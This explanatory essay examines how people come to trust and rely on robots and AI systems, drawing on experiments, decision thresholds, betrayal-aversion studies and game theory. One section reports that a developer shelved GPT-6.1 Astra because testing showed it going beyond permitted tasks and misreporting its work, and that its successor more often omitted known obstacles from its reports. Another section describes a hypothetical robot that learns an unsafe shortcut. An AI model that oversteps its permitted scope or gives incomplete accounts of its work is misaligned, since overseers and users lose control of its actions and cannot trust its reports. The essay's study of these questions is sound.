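Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, found that information about errors can lower trust. They studied 500 people's attitudes to using large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for health information. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. Four other groups read cards about the risks, and two of those groups also learned how the models produce errors. Everyone then looked at the same prepared conversations with a chatbot. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations on average, and by more when they dealt specifically with health.

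This does not necessarily contradict Dzindolet and colleagues, whose users were trying to make sense of errors that had occurred. An explanation can make an error seem less alarming to someone who has seen it, but someone who has seen no errors learns from it that they happen. Hearing about the blocked lift may relieve a nurse after a late delivery, but on the robot's first day it gives a nurse a new worry.

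Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a language model. Compared with the disclaimer, confidence was higher among people who knew more about AI and lower among people who enjoyed analytical thinking less. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the cards improved people's decisions, and someone who has just learned about the risks may be right to feel less confident.

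### Errors, compliance and actions that people can undo

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had a robot in a home ask participants to do unusual things, such as pour orange juice on a plant. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for others it moved erratically and gave faulty replies. The faults clearly lowered people's ratings of its reliability and trustworthiness, but seemed to have little effect on whether they did what it asked. Of the 40 participants, 27 poured the juice. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate effect on compliance.

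Whether people could undo an action did affect their willingness to carry it out. Smithson cited this experiment to support his view that uncertainty damages trust less when a decision is reversible. But the result concerns what people did, and reversibility can change that without changing trust. The nurse sends the robot for an antibiotic only if its chance of success is above 0.86, but this threshold would fall to 0.75 if a doctor could undo half the harm of a late dose. She would then send a robot with a 0.80 chance of success, even though she trusts it no more than before.

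Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, examined a decision with much more at stake. Participants first dealt with a robot in an ordinary task to see how it behaved. Then the experimenters set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and participants had to choose whether to follow the robot's directions. They followed it even when they had just seen it fail.

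The two experiments show that participants relied on the robot, but not how much they trusted it. Although the experiments are often taken as proof that people trust robots too much, participants may have had other reasons to follow the robot. They may have assumed that a university would not let a robot lead them into a fire, or that the researchers would replace the plant. They may also have thought that a robot built for emergencies had information they lacked. And a person in a smoky corridor has little time to consider what a robot did ten minutes ago.

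*A matter of consequences*, a later paper, reports two studies of how errors affect trust. In one, 154 people responded to an interactive story about a robot. In the other, six people met a real robot repeatedly over three weeks. Errors reduced trust more if they came early and had severe consequences. The failure in the evacuation experiment also came early, but during an ordinary task in which an error could do little harm, which may be one reason people overlooked it. However, six people are too few to show how trust usually develops over three weeks, and the people responding to the story faced no real risk.

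Alan Wagner, who worked on the evacuation experiment, was still reporting in 2024 that people tend to rely on robots when they should not. In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, a summary of a talk, he warns that this can put them in more danger. He also worked on the simulated evacuation with explanations, so much of the evidence on evacuations comes from one group of researchers. Independent replications with real smoke would be valuable, if an ethics committee allowed them.

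### Trust compared with self-confidence

The threshold of 0.86 assumes that the nurse would certainly fetch the antibiotic in time herself. Suppose instead that she would manage it with probability q. If she fails, the dose is late and she loses L, the harm from a late dose, so fetching it herself is worth −(1 − q)L on average. Sending the robot is worth pG − (1 − p)L, where p is its probability of success and G is the value of the walk she saves. She should send the robot if

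pG − (1 − p)L > −(1 − q)L.

Adding L to both sides gives p(G + L) > qL, so the condition is

p > q × L / (G + L).

Her doubts about her own performance therefore lower the threshold that the robot has to meet. On busy evenings, when she would fetch the drug in time on 80 of 100 occasions, the threshold falls from 0.86 to 0.69. Dividing both sides by q gives p/q > L/(G + L), so her decision depends on the ratio of the robot's chance of success to her own.

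The nurse's self-confidence is her estimate of q, her own chance of success. Suppose the robot has a 0.75 chance of success, which she judges correctly. If she also judges her own chance correctly, at 0.80, she sends the robot. If she puts it at 0.95, her threshold rises to 0.81 and she goes herself. Her only mistake is about herself, though an observer might conclude that she distrusts the robot. Low self-confidence causes the opposite error. If she puts her own chance at 0.60 when it is really 0.80, she would send a robot with a 0.55 chance of success, although she would do better to go herself.

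Lee and Moray studied operators of a simulated plant and concluded that people generally used automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise. Zhou and colleagues similarly note that reliance depends on people's confidence in their own judgement and on the alternatives they have. This is a problem in health, because people who ask a chatbot about a drug often cannot judge the answer. They may be more confident about whether to ask a chatbot than about whether its answer is right.

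A manager who wants the overconfident nurse to use the robot more would do better to show her records of how often she has been late than to try to improve her opinion of the robot, which could waste a lot of effort. If she were underconfident instead, seeing the same records could lead her to rely on the robot less.

### Disposition to trust and dislike of uncertainty

People may also differ in how readily they trust and how much uncertainty they can tolerate. In 2018, Smithson knew of no studies of how these traits affect trust in robots, and thought they might matter little because trust depends so much on context.

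In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people completed 40 trials in which they made an initial judgement, received a recommendation from an automated aid and then gave a final answer. After the 40 trials, people trusted a more reliable aid more, but their general propensity to trust still predicted their trust in the aid, whichever of two questionnaires the researchers used.

That is slightly surprising, because if people updated their estimates using Jøsang's formula with a prior weight of 2, even changing the base rate from 0 to 1 would move the expected probability by less than 0.05 after 40 trials. People may give their initial outlook more weight than the formula does. Or the result may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires, since someone who gives generous answers about trust in general may do the same for a particular machine.

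Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, says that user characteristics affect trust less than characteristics of the robot or the task, a ranking that comes from an earlier analysis by Hancock and colleagues. That analysis had few studies of user traits to include, and a small average effect could hide large effects of particular traits. *A matter of consequences* found that the effect of a robot's errors varied with people's personalities, expectations and previous experience.

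Knowledge of AI also has an effect, though the findings seem to conflict. Among people in Zhou and colleagues' study who saw no risk information, those with less understanding of language models trusted them more. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people with more knowledge of AI relied more on a conversational system's advice. Both results could be right, since one is about trust and the other about reliance. People who know a tool's weaknesses may trust it less overall but be more willing to use it where they expect it to work.

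Evidence on intolerance of uncertainty is harder to find. The closest is from the trust game between people, in which participants who disliked unknown odds were somewhat less likely to trust their partners. With a delivery robot, intolerance could make people more or less willing to rely on it. A nurse who can't bear not knowing where the antibiotic is will want to carry it herself, but one who can't bear the risk of getting held up on the ward and forgetting it may be glad to send the robot. Both would get the same score on a questionnaire that measures intolerance of uncertainty in general, so researchers would need to ask separately about doubts about the outcome and doubts about the means.

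### When trust and reliance move apart

According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier experiments found that the complexity and uncertainty of a task significantly affected people's reliance on AI systems but not their trust in them. This suggests that trust is not the main cause of reliance. The comparison with self-confidence suggests that reliance can change while trust does not because a harder task can reduce the nurse's confidence in herself, or increase what she would lose from a mistake, without changing her opinion of the machine.

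Trust and task difficulty together affected whether the grocery robot's supervisors let it try a task. They earned 3 points if they let it try and it succeeded, lost 4 if it failed, and scored nothing if they stepped in first. Letting it try was therefore worthwhile if its chance of success was above 4/7, or about 0.57. Most supervisors were more likely to step in when their trust was low, particularly if obstacles made the task hard. Mangalindan and colleagues inferred this trust partly from the supervisors' interventions, so some link between low trust and stepping in was built into the estimates, but the estimates also agreed with the supervisors' survey answers.

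A machine's reliability can also affect results without affecting how much people say they trust it. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, describes an experiment in which pilots used a system that highlighted information but could be wrong. The system's reliability affected the outcome of the experiment but had no measurable effect on the pilots' reported trust. The pilots knew beforehand that the system could be wrong, so they may already have allowed for this in their ratings.

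Trust can also rise without any improvement in performance. In Heron and Lau's (2026) *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, people worked with a real robot to investigate the disappearance of a fictional one. In one puzzle, they had to identify a culprit among 24 suspects by asking the real robot yes-or-no questions. In another, they had to locate the missing robot and could choose whether to ask for help. One version of the real robot offered encouragement and help when people seemed frustrated, while the other gave only brief answers. People trusted the encouraging version more, at least when it could understand their speech, but solved the puzzles no more accurately. The study was a small pilot, and the researchers could not assign everyone at random.

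*Personalized to Persuade* examined reliance more directly. Participants made a decision, talked to one of four versions of an AI system and then decided again. The versions differed in warmth and in how far they adapted their replies to the user. In every group, between 38 and 44 per cent of people switched from approval to rejection. Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance, and the evidence for this was weak (p = .040). A friendly manner may therefore affect people's decisions less than their feelings about the system.

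Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* that trust and reliance may operate independently. They interviewed eight computer science students about explanations of electrical engineering, some written by people and some by AI. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help because they feared looking stupid or being a nuisance. They doubted AI systems but used them constantly. One student called AI "terrible at math" but still used it when stuck at two in the morning.

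Eight interviews are too few to establish a general pattern, and the study relied on students' own accounts of their habits. The students' reasons also fit the threshold for relying without any new theory. Embarrassment is a drawback of asking a person, as the walk to the pharmacy is a drawback of doing without the robot. When the alternative has greater drawbacks, G is larger and people need less trust to use the machine. At two in the morning teaching assistants are asleep, so q, the chance of getting help from one, is close to zero.

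Some cases are harder to explain. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants followed most of a bad assistant's final advice even though they had a low opinion of it and no obvious embarrassment to avoid. They may have doubted themselves even more than the assistant, or found it easier to agree. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask participants how well they expected to do alone, then vary how much effort it took to disagree.

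## Uncertainty about purpose, control and other machines

A nurse can't tell from counting a hospital robot's late deliveries whether it also copies her ward's drug orders to an insurer. Before relying on it, she may need to know what its makers want from it, who can currently control it, and what it will do when it meets a machine that serves someone else.

### Why doubt about honesty can do more harm

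Smithson thought that deception and betrayal do more lasting damage to trust than mistakes do. He concluded that doubt about a machine's honesty or good intentions would threaten trust more than doubt about its competence. He cited no experiment comparing these two kinds of doubt about machines, but a comparison of two human porters suggests why he might be right.

Suppose one porter forgets one delivery in twenty, regardless of what is in the box. The nurse can then use his record with dressings to estimate how often he will forget morphine. Another porter is a thief who chooses which boxes to steal. He might deliver 1,000 boxes of dressings on time while he waits for a box of morphine. With a base rate of 0.5, Jøsang's formula would put his chance of success at 0.999, which is about right for dressings but doesn't predict what he will do with morphine. The forgetful porter can also warn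 the nurse that he forgets more on early shifts, but she would have to doubt any warning from the thief.

Apologies may work differently too. Tomlinson and colleagues found that an apology repaired trust better when the offender took responsibility than when they blamed someone else. Kramer and Lewicki suggest an exception for breaches of integrity, where a denial may work better. A porter who admits he lied, rather than that he forgot once, gives the nurse a reason to doubt his apology as well.

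Competence can still matter more when the other party has nothing to gain. The nurse should send pillowcases with the thief, for example, because hardly anybody steals them. Ill will is also more dangerous in someone who is good at acting on it. In experiments, participants demanded extra compensation for a risk from another person when that person was competent and had opposing interests, but not merely because the risk came from a person. When the person had opposing interests but lacked competence, participants preferred the risk from a person.

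### Betrayal aversion

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested whether people treat the risk that a stranger will let them down like any other bet. A first player could take a sure $10 or a chance of receiving either $15 or $8. In the trust version, an anonymous second player chose either a fair outcome, which paid both players $15, or a selfish one, which paid the first player $8 and the second $22. In the other two versions, a lottery decided. One lottery also paid a second person $15 or $22, so the first player's choice still affected someone else, while the other paid only the first player.

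Bohnet and Zeckhauser let first players choose between a certain $10 and a chance that paid either $15 or $8. They asked each player for the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would take the chance. Players took the chance if their figure was no higher than the real probability, which they did not know, and otherwise received $10. Their figure could not change the real probability, so they had no reason to misstate their minimum. A player who cared only about average earnings would name 2/7, or about 0.29, because taking the chance could gain $5 or lose $2.

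| Version | First players | Mean minimum probability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery that pays only the first player | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Lottery that also pays a second person | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Second person decides | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

First players demanded a much higher probability when a person decided. Nine of the 31 second players were fair, so trusting them paid almost exactly $10 on average, but the median first player would have refused.

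The answers give a rough dollar value for the harm of betrayal. Someone who cares about average results and demands a probability of 0.54 must regard the bad outcome as worth about $4.10, since 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4.1 is about 10. The outcome pays $8, so for this person being betrayed is as bad as losing $3.90. The most common answer in the trust version was 0.75, which implies that receiving $8 from a selfish partner feels as bad as losing $5. In the threshold for relying, the harm of betrayal would be part of L, the loss from failure.

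Bohnet and Zeckhauser admit that other motives could produce the same figures. First players may have disliked giving up control, judging a stranger's character or profiting from a stranger's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser favour betrayal as the explanation because in other experiments employers paid to punish workers who took a high wage and then shirked. This shows that people resent betrayal after it happens, but not that the first players were trying to avoid it. Some players may also have named the share of strangers who ought to be fair instead of the share they would need.

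The basic result also holds beyond American students. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found that people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States generally demanded a higher probability of a good outcome when another person decided than when chance did. But Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) contrasted betrayal aversion with "principled trustfulness". If people trust strangers partly on principle, they might take a risk with a person that they would refuse in a lottery. Evans and Krueger's participants took the risk more often with a person than with a random number generator. The difference in method may explain part of the disagreement, because these participants chose whether to take a stated risk, whereas Bohnet and Zeckhauser's players named the minimum probability they would accept.

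Another difficulty is that people may refuse to trust simply because they dislike unknown odds, as the trust game run by Li, Turmunkh and Wakker suggested. In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo separated this motive from concern about betrayal by pairing some participants with a human and others with a machine that reproduced human choices with the same probabilities. The type of partner did not alter participants' attitudes to unknown odds or their beliefs about how others behave. Participants still trusted humans less than the machine, even after the analysis accounted for those attitudes and beliefs.

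This supports betrayal aversion and suggests that people might not feel it towards a machine. However, the machine in the experiment only imitated people's choices. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports contrary evidence from Fabian Dvorak's team at the University of Konstanz, who had an AI system make choices that affected other people's earnings. The results need not conflict, because a player who knows that a machine copies human choices can estimate its behaviour from experience of people, but has less idea what a chatbot will do. The player may also resent a person who left the choice to a chatbot.

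### Whether a machine can betray anyone

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between ways of predicting what something will do. One is the design stance, which bases the prediction on what the thing's designers built it to do. The nurse takes this stance if she expects the robot to stop at a trolley because its makers gave it a sensor for that purpose. Another is the intentional stance, which treats the thing as a roughly rational agent and bases the prediction on what it believes and wants. She takes this stance if she expects the robot to use the ramp because it "wants" to reach the ward and "thinks" the lift is busy.

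Smithson thought the design stance suited most dealings with machines. Trust based on it goes wrong only if the trustor misjudges the machine's reliability or misunderstands its purpose. Someone who takes the intentional stance can also credit the machine with goodwill it doesn't have. But Dennett argued that this stance predicts behaviour very well, even that of a thermostat, and people may have no practical alternative when a machine is too complicated to predict from its design.

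Being able to predict a machine by treating it as if it had wants doesn't mean that it can betray anyone. We can say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees, but it hasn't promised anyone a warm room. If the robot sends drug orders to an insurer, the manufacturer may have betrayed the nurse by breaking a promise of confidentiality, and so may the hospital's managers if they knew. Smithson allows for this when he writes that people can take the design stance towards a robot and the intentional stance towards its "puppeteers". Nickel, a philosopher who has written about medical AI, similarly holds that users expect the system to serve its purpose but blame its designers if it fails.

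This works less well for behaviour that nobody intended. Suppose the robot learns by trial and error that it finishes more deliveries if it leaves its drawer unlocked. The nurse could use the intentional stance to predict that the robot will save time in other risky ways, but no designer meant to expose the drugs. Its makers may have been negligent in releasing the robot without checking what it had learned. They would betray the nurse if they found out about the drawer and kept quiet.

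Betrayal aversion may therefore still affect how people treat products, because most products come from someone who could have broken a promise. The experiment by Delle Foglie and colleagues does not show how people would respond to a manufacturer that profits at their expense. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same machine with the same odds and telling only one group that its programmer earns more whenever the machine's choice is selfish.

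### Faults, intruders and operators

Smithson distinguished malfunctions that begin inside a machine from those that outsiders cause through sabotage or hacking. If a worn wheel makes a hospital robot late, the delays show up in its record. An intruder who wants to read the ward's drug orders has a reason to keep the robot punctual, because delays might prompt an investigation. The hijacked robot would still be reliable in the ordinary sense, but it would serve the intruder as well as the nurse.

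| Problem | Effect on delivery times | Who may have betrayed the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| A worn wheel slows the robot | More late deliveries | Nobody, unless the makers hid the defect |
| An intruder copies the drug orders | None | The manufacturer, if it promised security that it did not provide |
| Managers secretly watch staff through the robot's camera | None | The managers |
| The robot learns to leave its drawer unlocked | Perhaps fewer late deliveries | The manufacturer, if it knew and kept quiet |

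The intruder has wronged the nurse but has not betrayed her, since she never trusted the intruder with anything. The managers have betrayed her, and they didn't need to hack the robot because they already control it. Who controls the robot and whom it serves are therefore separate questions, and better security would address only the first.

A long record of successful deliveries is weaker evidence against an attack than against a fault. Wheels wear out at much the same rate whatever the robot is carrying, but an intruder can wait until the drawer contains something worth stealing. Some precautions that work against faults also fail against attacks. If each robot breaks down on one trip in 100, and breakdowns are independent, two robots carrying the same drug will both break down on one trip in 10,000. But an intruder who can take over one of them can probably take over the other by the same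 method.

A more capable robot can even increase the harm. A robot that opens doors and chooses its own route is more useful to both the hospital and a thief. To judge this risk, the nurse needs evidence about who can change the software and whether the drawer has a lock that the software cannot open. Smithson pointed out that a machine's security may have little to do with its main job, so the engineer who knows most about the robot's punctuality may be the wrong person to ask about its security.

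### A developer that doubted its own system

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks that needed less human assistance, because of doubts about its conduct. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without asking, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

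Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to stop before finishing, but worse at staying within users' limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while also letting it push through obstacles.

In the exchange that Smithson describes, the permitted scope shows how much control the user has given up over how the work is done. A model that exceeds this scope takes more control than the user gave it, and if it then reports its work inaccurately, the user may never find out. Such a model could score as an improvement on a measure that counts only finished tasks.

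In this case, OpenAI applied a standard of proof for the model's conduct separate from its standard for capability, using evidence from its own tests. The case shows little about users' trust, because OpenAI decided before users could form an opinion of the model. The decision also does not mean that the model had malicious aims. A system can exceed its permissions because its training rewarded finished work, and people could still have good reason not to rely on it.

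OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's safety summary, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed similarly to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, so a user who reads that a job is finished may still need to ask about obstacles. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra does not show how much the new model improved on the shelved version.

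### Whose interests a driverless car serves

A machine can be honest, secure and capable, and still serve someone other than the person relying on it. For example, people want other people's driverless cars to sacrifice their passengers when that would save more lives, but prefer not to own such a car. Smithson describes this as a free-rider problem, in which everyone would like to benefit from a rule that others follow.

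Suppose in a rare emergency a car must either kill its one passenger or kill five pedestrians. A person who is equally likely to be any of the six has a 5/6 chance of dying if cars protect their passengers, but only 1/6 if cars minimise deaths. People can therefore sincerely want all cars to minimise deaths. But a buyer knows she will be the passenger in her own car, so she is safer in one that protects its passengers, whatever rule other cars follow.

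If the manufacturer keeps the rule secret, neither the passenger nor the pedestrian knows whose interests the car puts first. In Lee and See's terms, this is doubt about purpose. Publishing the rule would remove the doubt but might not increase trust. If the car minimises deaths, pedestrians could trust it more, but a passenger who had assumed it would protect her might trust it less. If she learned the rule only after buying the car, she might feel betrayed by the manufacturer even though the car worked as its designers intended.

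A car also makes small choices all day, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how fast to pass a school, and these can move risk between the passenger and other people. They matter even if, as a sceptic could fairly argue, such emergencies are too rare to affect a sensible buyer and no car could predict so exactly who would die. Similarly, a hospital robot with orders from two wards must make one of them wait. A nurse who thinks of it as her ward's robot may mistake the delay for a failure when the robot is following a priority the hospital considers sensible.

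Other drivers also rely on a driverless car, even though it doesn't serve them. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) designed a controller for cars that repeatedly merge into the same drivers' lane. If drivers learn that a car always gives way, some refuse to let it in. The controller therefore estimates whether a driver thinks the car is assertive or defensive, and plans manoeuvres that influence this belief. Earlier controllers kept drivers uncertain by behaving unpredictably, which reduced trust.

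The new controller weighs influence against trust using a number β between 0 and 1:

belief cost = β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost.

The influence cost is high when the driver expects the car to give way, and the trust cost is high when the car behaves erratically. At β = 1 only the influence cost counts, and at β = 0 only the trust cost. Mun and colleagues report that the controller completed merges about as well as the unpredictable controllers and earned significantly more trust.

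"Trust" here largely means that other drivers find the car's behaviour clear. They might trust it less if they knew it chose its movements partly to make them yield. In defence of the design, a car that nobody lets in can also cause delays and danger, and human drivers assert themselves in the same way. Other drivers can reasonably trust the car to be predictable, but not to put their convenience first.

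### Two opposed machines

Merging resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, and worst if neither swerves. Smithson used a game like this to show how two machines that work as their programmers intended could still produce a disaster.

In his example, machines A and B fight on opposite sides. Each counts a death on its own side as −4 and an enemy death as +1, and each can choose between two strategies. The table gives the expected results in thousands, with A's first.

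| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | −1, −1.5 | −2, 0.5 |
| **A2** | 1, −2 | −3.5, −3 |

For example, if the machines choose A1 and B1, A expects an even chance of 1,000 deaths on its own side and 1,000 certain deaths on the other, so its result is −4/2 + 1 = −1. The machines' estimates sometimes differ, and in this case B expects only an even chance of the 1,000 deaths on its side that A treats as certain.

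Each machine treats the other's two strategies as equally likely. A1 averages −1.5 for A and A2 averages −1.25, so A picks A2. B1 averages −1.75 for B and B2 averages −1.25, so B picks B2. They get −3.5 and −3, which is worse for both than any other combination.

The machines' arithmetic is correct, but each assumes its opponent is equally likely to choose either option, even though the opponent is also calculating. A should choose A2 only if the probability of B1 is above 3/7, and B should choose B2 only if the probability of A1 is above 1/3. A probability of 1/2 exceeds both thresholds, so each machine takes the aggressive option. If A could model B's reasoning, it would predict B2 and choose A1, which would limit its loss to 2. But if both machines made this correction, they would end up at A1 and B1, where each could do better by switching back to its aggressive option.

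Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither side can improve by changing its own plan alone. The game has one at A2 and B1 and another at A1 and B2, but each machine prefers a different one. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the machines choose at random. A must use A1 with probability x, chosen so that B1 and B2 are equally good for B:

−1.5x − 2(1 − x) = 0.5x − 3(1 − x), which gives x = 1/3.

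B must use B1 with probability y, chosen so that A1 and A2 are equally good for A:

−y − 2(1 − y) = y − 3.5(1 − y), which gives y = 3/7.

The average results are then about −1.57 for A and −1.83 for B, much better than −3.5 and −3. But the machines still reach the worst outcome with probability 2/3 × 4/7, or about 38 per cent. Both would do better by choosing A1 and B1 if they could commit to those choices. People working alongside a machine that randomises also cannot know what it will do next, even if they understand its program perfectly.

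Smithson claimed that the game is Chicken whatever positive values the machines give to deaths. That is too strong. Count an enemy death as 1 for each machine, and let a and b be the weights that A and B give to deaths on their own sides. The results become:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 1 − a/2, 1/2 − b/2 | −a/2, 1/2 |
| **A2** | 1, −b/2 | 1/2 − a, 1 − b |

He is right that machines which treat each other's strategies as equally likely always pick A2 and B2. A2's results add up to 1/2 more than A1's, and B2's add up to 1 more than B1's, whatever a and b are. But in Chicken, giving way must also be the better choice for each side when the other does not. For A this means −a/2 > 1/2 − a, or a > 1. For B it means −b/2 > 1 − b, or b > 2. A must therefore weight lives on its own side more heavily than enemy lives, and B must weight lives on its own side more than twice as heavily as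 lives on A's side. The conditions differ because the two sides face different losses.

Smithson's weights of 4 satisfy both conditions, but more moderate weights may not. If b is 1.5, B does better with B2 whatever A does. A machine that values its own side's lives at four times the enemy's should then choose A1. This makes the game easier to predict, and A can avoid the worst outcome if it knows B's weight. If a is also below 1, A2 is always better for A, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which both machines have good reason to choose the aggressive option, although both would do better at A1 and B1.

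The soldiers who depend on A may have no doubts about its competence, loyalty or security, and still not know whether it is about to meet a machine like B. Testing A alone would not tell them, because the outcome of an encounter depends on how B weighs lives and predicts A's actions. Smithson noted that honest communication could solve such problems for networked driverless cars, but that enemies often cannot use it. Radio messages between two merging cars could settle which goes first, though a passenger would then depend on the other car's message being true.

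## When the machine states its own uncertainty

A machine can also display its own uncertainty to the person relying on it. A nurse who knows only a delivery robot's overall record can't tell its reliable daytime trips from its less reliable night ones. If the robot displayed an estimate of its reliability for each delivery, she could compare it with her threshold of 0.86, use the robot by day and make other arrangements at night. Engineers have built such displays into cars and robots, and language models sometimes hedge their answers. Experiments show that people respond to these signals, but not always in ways that improve their decisions.

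### Two effects of a stated confidence

A machine's stated confidence can change how often people rely on it overall, or it can help them tell its good outputs from its bad ones. Suppose a program recommends a drug dose for each of 100 patients, and 80 are right. A doctor can follow a recommendation or work out the dose herself.

| What the doctor sees | Recommendations she follows | Wrong ones among them | Her accuracy on the rest | Patients who get the right dose |
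|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated confidence | 100 | 20 | – | 80 |
| The same warning on every recommendation | 75 | 15 | 60% | 75 |
| Low confidence on 25, of which 10 are right | 75 | 5 | 60% | 85 |
| Low confidence on 25, of which 10 are right | 75 | 5 | 40% | 80 |

The warning in the second row makes the doctor more cautious, so she sets 25 recommendations aside. She has no basis for choosing which ones, so on average she discards 20 good ones and five bad ones. Five more patients get the wrong dose than before, but a researcher who counts only the wrong recommendations she follows would see an improvement, because she follows fewer of them.

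In the third row, the program reports low confidence in the recommendations that are most often wrong. The doctor again sets aside 25 recommendations, but now she is right on 15 of those patients, where the program would have been right on 10. In the last row, the program's confidence is just as accurate, but the patients who are difficult for the program are equally difficult for her, so she gains nothing.

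The doctor benefits from setting aside a group of recommendations only if she would be right more often than the program on that group. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which participants accepted more recommendations when the displayed confidence was high than when it was low. Their decisions were no better, because they also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. The same rule applies to general warnings. A doctor who is right on 90 per cent of all doses should follow this program less often, even if she can't tell from the warning which recommendations are wrong.

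Engineers call a stated confidence calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that 70 per cent of the outputs marked "70 per cent" are right. Calibration alone may not help a user decide which outputs to question. If a program gets 80 per cent of doses right and displays "80 per cent" beside every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor has no reason to question one dose more than another.

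### A car that displays its doubts

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, studied people who had to act within seconds on a machine's confidence. In virtual reality, 26 participants aged 18 to 34 crossed a two-lane street without traffic lights at night as a driverless car approached at 30 kilometres an hour. The car always stopped and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road, but participants did not know this in advance.

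In two conditions, a screen on the front of the car showed "Pedestrian Detected" and a confidence of 90 or 20 per cent. In the other two, the car's movement indicated its confidence. The car slowed down, sped up again and then stopped, and did so more abruptly when its confidence was low. Each participant went through all four conditions.

Participants trusted the car more and felt safer when it displayed a percentage than when it hesitated. They also trusted it more when its confidence was high. In interviews afterwards, 12 said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, one of whom saw this as a sign of "the system's honesty". Eight said they would trust it less, including two who doubted that a driverless car should make mistakes at all. Another four said they would trust it more only if the displayed confidence was high.

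People in the first two groups may have agreed about what the display showed. Trust includes judgements of both sincerity and capability, and a figure of 20 per cent is evidence that the car is sincere but also that it is less capable. Someone who worries mainly that manufacturers hide faults could reasonably trust the car more after seeing the figure, while someone who worries about being run over could trust it less. A single trust score combines these judgements, so the average depends on which worry is more common among participants.

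The percentage was also easy to misread. It represented the car's confidence in detecting the pedestrian and predicting that they would cross, and the car was designed to stop when unsure. A low figure therefore didn't mean the car was likely to drive on, but pedestrians had no way to know this. Four participants thought the number was the battery level. The projected crossing indicated that people could walk, while "20 per cent" seemed to indicate that they shouldn't, so people may have trusted the car less because its signals conflicted as well as because it expressed doubt. Some participants said they would wait for 100 per cent, although a car that reported its confidence accurately would almost never display that figure.

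Luo and colleagues conclude that displaying uncertainty can increase trust, but their experiment cannot establish this because it included no cars that hid their uncertainty. It shows only that people preferred cars that displayed a percentage to cars that hesitated. Even that preference may have been due to the braking, which was smooth in the cars with a screen but not in the hesitating cars. Because every car stopped, the experiment also could not test whether the display helped people to cross when it was safe and wait when it was not.

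Results are weaker for robots that can do less harm. Luo and colleagues describe two online studies by Cumbal and colleagues in which displaying a delivery robot's confidence made the robot seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures. Luo and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to a machine's confidence when a mistake could injure them. This is plausible, though the studies also differed in their displays and settings.

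### Hedging in words

Language models can express doubt in their answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional search engine, half of which were correct. For some participants, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

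In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites this experiment as evidence that hedging does not improve accuracy, which contradicts the reported result for first-person hedges.

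The hedges could have improved accuracy by making participants rely on the system less, even though they were placed at random and could not help anyone identify the wrong answers. The system was right on half of the yes-or-no questions, which is no better than a coin toss, and participants were free to look for answers elsewhere. Relying on it less would therefore help if their own searches were right more than half the time. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues attributes the gain to people following fewer incorrect answers, which is consistent with this explanation. The same hedges might have made people less accurate if the system had been right 90 per cent of the time.

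Small differences in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4 per cent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68 per cent of answers that began with the plain phrase "I would answer it's", so "pretty sure" seems to have worked as a mild warning. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 answers per phrase, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

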